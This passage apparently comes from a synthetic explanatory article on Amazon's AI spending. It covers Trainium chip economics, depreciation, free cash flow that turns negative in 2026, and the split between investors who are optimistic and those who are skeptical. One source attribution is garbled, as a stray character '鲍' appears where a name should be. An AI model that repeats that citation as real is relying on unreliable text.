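Every chip in the table is a good investment, and profit rises every year, but cash flow gets worse until purchases stop growing in year five. The year-four figures would look healthy even if demand were about to collapse, because they are based on every chip staying rented.

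Profit also depends on how long Amazon expects the equipment to last. If it expected three years instead of five, depreciation would be $5,000 a year and the annual profit on each chip would halve to $2,000. Cash flow would be the same until Amazon had to buy a replacement.

Jassy's real figures are a little less favorable than the example. He said in July that servers and networking equipment take slightly less than three years on average to break even and last at least five to six years. Data centers' two-year lead time makes the early years worse, but the buildings last more than 30 years, so each can house five or six generations of equipment.

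In the second quarter, Amazon spent $54.2 billion on property and equipment, 68% more than a year earlier. Depreciation and similar charges, which also cover some video content and leases, rose by 31% to $20.0 billion (Amazon). Much of the difference will reduce profit in later years.

Free cash flow was $38.2 billion in 2024, according to Amazon. It has fallen steadily since then.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
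|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's operations bring in more cash than ever, so the whole decline comes from spending. Capital spending was $75.9 billion in the third quarter, 鲍 reports, up from $53.1 billion in the second. Some of that may have paid for equipment that had already arrived. In the first half of the year, the value of property and equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for rose by $20.6 billion.

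Amazon spent about $172 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it keeps to its plan of about $220 billion for the year, it will spend only about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, so the cash drain should ease for a while. But Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more in 2027" (Millward). Amazon's long-term debt had already nearly doubled in the six months to the end of June, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion.

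The savings from Trainium are useful but limited compared with these totals. Saving $20 billion a year would be equal to about 9% of the 2026 budget. Amazon raised that budget by $20 billion in July, mainly because memory had become more expensive, so a single price rise could use up a year's savings. Amazon avoids paying Nvidia's margin when it designs its own accelerators, but it still pays the market price for memory.

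### The investors' dispute

Amazon's shares rose after the July results and fell after the October results, although AWS grew faster in the later quarter. In October, the shares first dropped 5% in after-hours trading (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*) and were later down 7% (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

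Investors had several reasons to sell Amazon's shares besides any doubts about AWS or its chips. Amazon earned $1.89 per share, while analysts had expected $1.97, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Advertising growth was also disappointing, and Amazon's forecast for fourth-quarter operating income was below analysts' estimates. Alphabet's shares had fallen sharply earlier the same day after it, too, reported weaker growth and heavy spending.

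Amazon's forecasts can also be cautious. It predicted third-quarter operating income of $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion and earned $28.1 billion.

Optimists believe Amazon is in the early years shown in the table above, and that cash flow will recover once spending grows more slowly than revenue. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from the current run rate of $184 billion would take growth of about 40% a year for five years, or about 18% a year for ten.

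Customers' contracts support this view. Most of AWS's AI capacity is going to customers under contracts of at least five years, longer than the servers take to break even. Amazon will recover its money if those customers pay in full, even if newer chips make the current ones obsolete. Herrera reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

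The optimists are right only if customers remain able to pay, Amazon controls its costs, and the chips last as long as Amazon expects. Jassy said that prices in signed contracts stay fixed, so Amazon will presumably bear the extra cost if memory prices rise before it has bought the equipment for a contract. Amazon would barely recover the cost of servers that wore out after three years.

Skeptics worry that one of the AI labs behind much of this demand could fail. If that happened in the second year of a contract, Amazon would own equipment that hadn't yet paid for itself.

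Even without a failure, depreciation will cut into profits. If $120 billion of this year's spending went on servers and networking equipment that last five years, depreciation would add $6 billion to AWS's expenses every quarter, about a third of its latest quarterly operating income. AWS would need that much extra revenue just to cover the depreciation, before paying for power or staff.

The skeptics would be right about the investment as a whole only if rents fell, or machines stood idle, before the equipment had paid for itself. There was little sign of that in October, when AWS was still filling capacity almost as fast as it could install it. Another year or two of negative cash flow wouldn't be enough to prove them right, since the optimists expect that too.

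Amazon's own chips reduce what it could lose in such a slump, because it has less money tied up in each one. But they might be harder to put to other uses. Amazon could rent a spare Nvidia GPU to almost any AI company or sell it second-hand, but for a spare Trainium chip it would need to find a customer whose software already runs on it.
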